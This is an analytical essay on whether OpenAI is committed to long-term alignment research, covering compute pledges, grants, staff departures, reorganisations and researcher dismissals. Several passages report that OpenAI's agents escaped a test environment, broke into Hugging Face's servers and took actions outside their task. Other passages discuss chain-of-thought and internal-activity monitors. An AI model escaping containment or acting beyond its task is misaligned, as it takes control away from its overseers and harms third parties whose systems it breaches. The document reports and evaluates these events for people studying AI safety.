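OpenAI has a reason for separating product safety from long-term safety less sharply than its critics do. Its March 2025 essay *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to imagine AGI arriving in a single jump, from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. If AGI arrived that way, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as practice. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from what goes wrong, a policy OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

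OpenAI also said that it looks for safety methods that work better as models become more capable. Its examples included AI-written criticism that helps people notice flaws in a model's output, and deliberative alignment, which uses o1's reasoning to improve o1's own alignment. The company said it believed that greater intelligence could help align superintelligence, but conceded that "it's not yet proven".

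If progress is as continuous as OpenAI expects, a method that makes o1 follow written rules is an early version of one that might work on much stronger systems, and deliberative alignment satisfies premise 3. If progress is instead discontinuous at some point, success with o1 is little evidence of whether the method would work on systems after that point. The disagreement is therefore about how AI will progress, which the 2024 paper cannot settle.

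Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, praised the essay for its openness but rejected three of its assumptions, including that AI would remain a mere tool. He argued that even if developers knew how to keep people in charge, competition would push companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, which would make them faster and better. He also doubted that property, basic rights and the rest of ordinary economic life would survive such systems. Both objections concern what happens after researchers have learned to align AI, so they are stronger evidence that OpenAI's plan is inadequate than that its research isn't long-term.

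Mowshowitz's third objection is to the forecast itself. He argued that progress had already included several abrupt changes, among them GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, and that the most important ones were still to come. The same new abilities could make a safety method stop working and make failures far more dangerous at the same time. He supported iterative deployment for the models of the time, but only if developers also used it to decide when to stop.

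The essay also drew criticism for its treatment of GPT-2, which OpenAI had at first withheld in 2019 for fear of malicious use. OpenAI now presented that decision as an example of the old, discontinuous way of thinking. Mowshowitz replied that nobody knew in advance what the model would make possible, and that holding back the full version let OpenAI find out while it could still reverse course. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, accused the company of rewriting history. He said OpenAI had already practiced iterative deployment with GPT-2 by releasing it in stages and sharing what it learned at each one. If they are right, the 2019 decision doesn't show that caution about a new model is a mistake.

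### Informal research and Pachocki's warning

OpenAI opened its Alignment Research Blog in December 2025 for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper. A member of the alignment team announced it in *Announcing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and recalled joining in January and finding "more safety research than I'd expected", much of it with nowhere to be published. The writer worked for OpenAI and was promoting the blog, but was well placed to know about the company's safety research.

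In the blog's first post, *Hello World*, OpenAI said that it researches how to develop and deploy AI safely, in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement. This is long-term work. A LessWrong commenter was disappointed, having hoped that a safety team would ask whether such AI could be safe at all and oppose it if not. An OpenAI researcher replied that the best evidence would come from studying one particular path and reporting whether attempts to fix its problems were failing. OpenAI then added a footnote saying that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". The blog also includes less ambitious work, such as a 2026 post introducing LASER, a technique for picking out the conversations most worth examining in a safety evaluation.

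By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, sounded much less confident than the company had in its 2025 essay. He wrote that OpenAI had no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, and was unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI. He thought that rewarding a model for following a written specification, as deliberative alignment does, was very effective in the average case but potentially brittle. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents had followed a rule against manipulating people but still taken other actions clearly outside their task.

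Pachocki wrote that GPT-6 Astra was "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, thanks to advances that OpenAI had been working on for a long time. To make up for the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring, the company was trying to train monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity. In 2024, the Superalignment team had hoped to use its features in a similar way. Pachocki also said that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own if necessary, and that he expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain general AI progress.

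## Whether publications show commitment

Premise 4, that publication on this scale shows real commitment, assumes that the number of papers measures how much alignment matters to OpenAI. The number also depends on what the company lets its researchers publish, and two people who left in 2024 said the company had become more restrictive. Miles Brundage complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could say in published research, according to Meyer's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed for Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish on the risks of AGI, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If they were right, OpenAI did more alignment research than it released, and the unreleased work probably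 included results that would have embarrassed the company.

Comparing companies by paper counts has the same problem. If Anthropic published twice as many safety papers as OpenAI in a year, it might care more about safety, or it might just have looser publishing rules. The totals also wouldn't show what share of its resources each company had put into the work. Compute, money and staff are better measures of priority, because a company can't use the same resources for both alignment and products.

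### Compute

OpenAI promised the Superalignment team a share of its computing power in advance, so its conduct can be judged against that promise. Kahn reported that the team never got close to 20%, citing about six people who knew its work. They said OpenAI reset the budget every quarter and gave the team far less than it had pledged. Researchers could request extra capacity between budgets, known as flex compute, but senior managers routinely refused this team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

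The sources spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and Altman returned. One said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

OpenAI could still argue that it had not broken its promise. One source said that nobody ever told the team how to count the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the second schedule, OpenAI would have until July 2027 to deliver. But a team can't plan experiments around compute that may arrive only in its last year, and the same source said the shortage had already held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

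According to the newsletter Tech Brew's April 2026 summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team received about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. This agrees with Kahn's sources, although some of the same people may have supplied both accounts. OpenAI had pledged a fixed amount of compute, and the size of the shortfall depends on how one reads that pledge. If, for illustration, the company's compute doubled over the following year, a pledge of 20% a year would have entitled the team to 10% of the new total, at least five times what it reportedly got. A pledge of 5% a year would have entitled it to 2.5%, making the shortfall much smaller.

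The version of the promise that Jason Kwon later gave US senators is even looser, because safety-related research can include work on the safety of current products. OpenAI could keep that promise while doing very little research on systems that people cannot check.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI responded by slowing some of its training, extending its monitoring and bringing in METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate.

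In an August statement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models. One OpenAI employee joked that this was "superalignment achieved". But this compute is used to watch OpenAI's own models at work, while the 20% pledged in 2023 was for research into aligning much stronger models. Altman said the company had also shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research, but he gave no percentage, so the amount can't be compared with the pledge.

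The slowdown is better evidence of commitment than any of the papers, because it delayed models that OpenAI wanted to build. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models for two weeks, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned run. Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, saw only self-interest in this, since no company wants to train models that break out of their containers and expose it to legal liability. A company indifferent to long-term safety might well have paused after such an incident too, which weakens the evidence. But such a company would probably have resumed once it had repaired its security, while Pachocki said that OpenAI was also using the delay to gather evidence of alignment.

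The episode also allows a rough comparison with OpenAI's rivals. The commentator janus was a little surprised that OpenAI was the first company to slow down publicly for safety reasons, and had assumed that most people there who worried about losing control of AI had left. Mowshowitz thought the step was substantial, but believed that the whole industry, including Anthropic, had invested so little in alignment that it was now hurting their business.

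### Money for outside researchers

In 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. This is about a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the choice of projects. The grant allowed the institute to support more of the proposals it had already vetted. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, so OpenAI's contribution would pay for between five large projects and about 110 small ones.

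Much of the work the fund supports is long-term, including subjects as far from any product as computational complexity and game theory. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to support research that would matter even if today's dominant methods turned out not to scale. It argued that companies like itself are best placed for work that needs frontier models and a great deal of compute, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. That is a sensible division of labour, but it makes the grant evidence of what OpenAI will pay others to do, while the charge against the company concerns the work it does itself.

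The sum is also small. DIGIT, a technology news site, called even the full £27 million a rounding error beside the trillions going into AI development. OpenAI was then nearing a valuation of $850 billion, though comparing grants with a valuation is somewhat unfair because a valuation is not a budget. A better comparison is with OpenAI's Fast Grants of 2023, which were worth $10 million, some of it paid by Eric Schmidt. Its support for outside alignment research does not seem to have grown nearly as fast as the company. OpenAI may not soon have another chance to contribute in the same way, since the institute's page for *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

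On 6 April, OpenAI (2026) announced the Safety Fellowship, which gives outside researchers a stipend, computing resources and OpenAI mentors from September 2026 to February 2027. Its priority subjects include ethics, privacy and the oversight of agents, and only some concern systems that people cannot check. Fellows get no access to OpenAI's internal systems, which limits what they can learn about its strongest models.

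OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media hours after the New Yorker published its investigation, as The Next Web pointed out. The company may have timed the announcement with the article in mind, but it is very unlikely to have created the programme in those few hours, since it had already arranged workspace for the fellows at a research centre in Berkeley.

### The people who left

In July 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner was excited about how OpenAI's researchers could develop prover-verifier games, but by late August he had left. Goldman names him among eight safety researchers who had recently left, along with Collin Burns, Jeff Wu and Yuri Burda, who had also worked on the papers that OpenAI's defenders cite. Counting Leike and Sutskever, at least three of the prover-verifier paper's six authors had left by then, as had at least three of the autoencoder paper's nine.

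These papers are therefore ambiguous evidence of commitment. They show what OpenAI's researchers could do in the first half of 2024, but a company that wanted more such research would have tried hard to keep the people who wrote them. Some continued their work elsewhere. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, followed Leike to Anthropic, so part of the work that critics say OpenAI abandoned may have continued at a competitor.

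Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI had lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff calls for some caution. He had quit in April, so he had not seen most of the changes he described, and he could not explain every resignation. He did not think the departures were coordinated, and said people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He also confirmed part of OpenAI's version, telling Goldman that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

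Leo Gao and Bowen Baker both stayed, and their later research supports his point. OpenAI lost a large part of its long-term safety staff in 2024 but kept enough to start new projects, which is roughly what one would expect if the work had lost priority without stopping.

Even if long-term safety work lost priority, that may not have been a mistake. Goldman notes that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun consider the danger from AGI overhyped. If they are right, OpenAI had less reason to keep its promises about superintelligence. They do not, however, dispute Kokotajlo's account of who left.

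### Integration and independence

OpenAI kept reorganising its safety staff. In October 2024 it disbanded the AGI Readiness team, whose leader, Brundage, was resigning, and moved the other members to different teams. The team had worked on policies to help the company and the wider world prepare for AGI. Meyer reports that OpenAI offered Brundage funding, compute credits and early access to models for his work outside the company, and that he hesitated because accepting might compromise his independence.

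The next team, Mission Alignment, had seven members and lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. OpenAI created it to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That job was very different from the Superalignment team's technical research on controlling superhuman systems, although The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment that team's successor. OpenAI said Mission Alignment's members would do similar work in their new roles (Çıtak, 2026).

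Neither of these two teams mainly did alignment research, so their closure is weak evidence about that research. It is stronger evidence about the standing of such teams within OpenAI, which had now closed three groups concerned with the arrival of AGI. The leaders of all three eventually left. Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment and then become "chief futurist", resigned in July 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*.

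Days later, Johannes Heidecke left and OpenAI merged safety and research, with Mark Chen, the chief research officer, placing the safety teams under Mia Glaese. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen explained that safety work should be integrated with the development of frontier models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A version of this argument dates from 2024, when Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered the possible benefits of moving the Superalignment researchers into the main research organisation, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

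According to The Next Web, critics of the 2026 merger replied that safety staff who report to research have less power to delay or block a product. Both sides can be right. A researcher who sits with the people training a model can influence choices that a separate team would hear about too late, but will find it harder to stop a launch, because the person who would have to back the objection is also responsible for the research. Integration therefore works well for problems that show up early and have a fix the research staff will accept, but badly when the only safe course is to wait.

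Glaese's background counts in OpenAI's favour, since she was also its head of alignment. But the merger was badly timed. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when news broke that those models had escaped their test environments.

The August dispute over Preparedness is largely about the same trade-off. OpenAI's spokesperson said the senior staff responsible for the separate risks all reported to Saachi Jain, Heidecke's interim replacement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, observed that nobody seemed to have lost a job, but that no single team now saw all the risks together. OpenAI had shifted authority over this area before. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps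 down abruptly*, its head of Preparedness stepped down in 2025 to work on healthcare, and the company said it had consolidated governance under an internal Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired that group, left OpenAI in July 2026.

The safety leaders' departures look less damning given that senior people in many other roles also left that summer. Axios counted the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy among those who left within about a month, as the company prepared to go public.

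### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had worked on some of its most clearly long-term projects. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had studied how to keep models' chains of thought monitorable, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not give details. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

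In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the accusations they had heard. They denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the resulting article had undermined their efforts to have companies limit such designs. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR. The letter says he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing. It also says that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material outside the company and kept his managers informed. According to the letter, Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's account, which she had already asked to have removed, and reported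 it within minutes.

Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts while OpenAI's investigation stays private. The letter's description of the researchers' working lives is more informative, and much of it favours the company. Korbak and colleagues wrote that until the week of their dismissal they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that OpenAI encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. They counted the summer's work with outside auditors among their proudest achievements. Balesni had talked to board members and senior executives about his work on commitments between companies, and understood that they supported it.

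The three also had unusually strong backgrounds for this work. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI was evidently still recruiting experienced safety researchers after losing others in 2024. But all three had begun the 2025 position paper on monitoring chains of thought before they joined, so OpenAI deserves less credit for it than their later employment there might suggest.

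In the letter, the researchers praised this freedom but complained that it may have ended. They wrote that if conduct that was normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October, everyone left at OpenAI had to guess what was allowed. That would be especially harmful to research on monitoring, which depends on companies and outside evaluators sharing their findings. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with such organisations, and to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor. They also asked it to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
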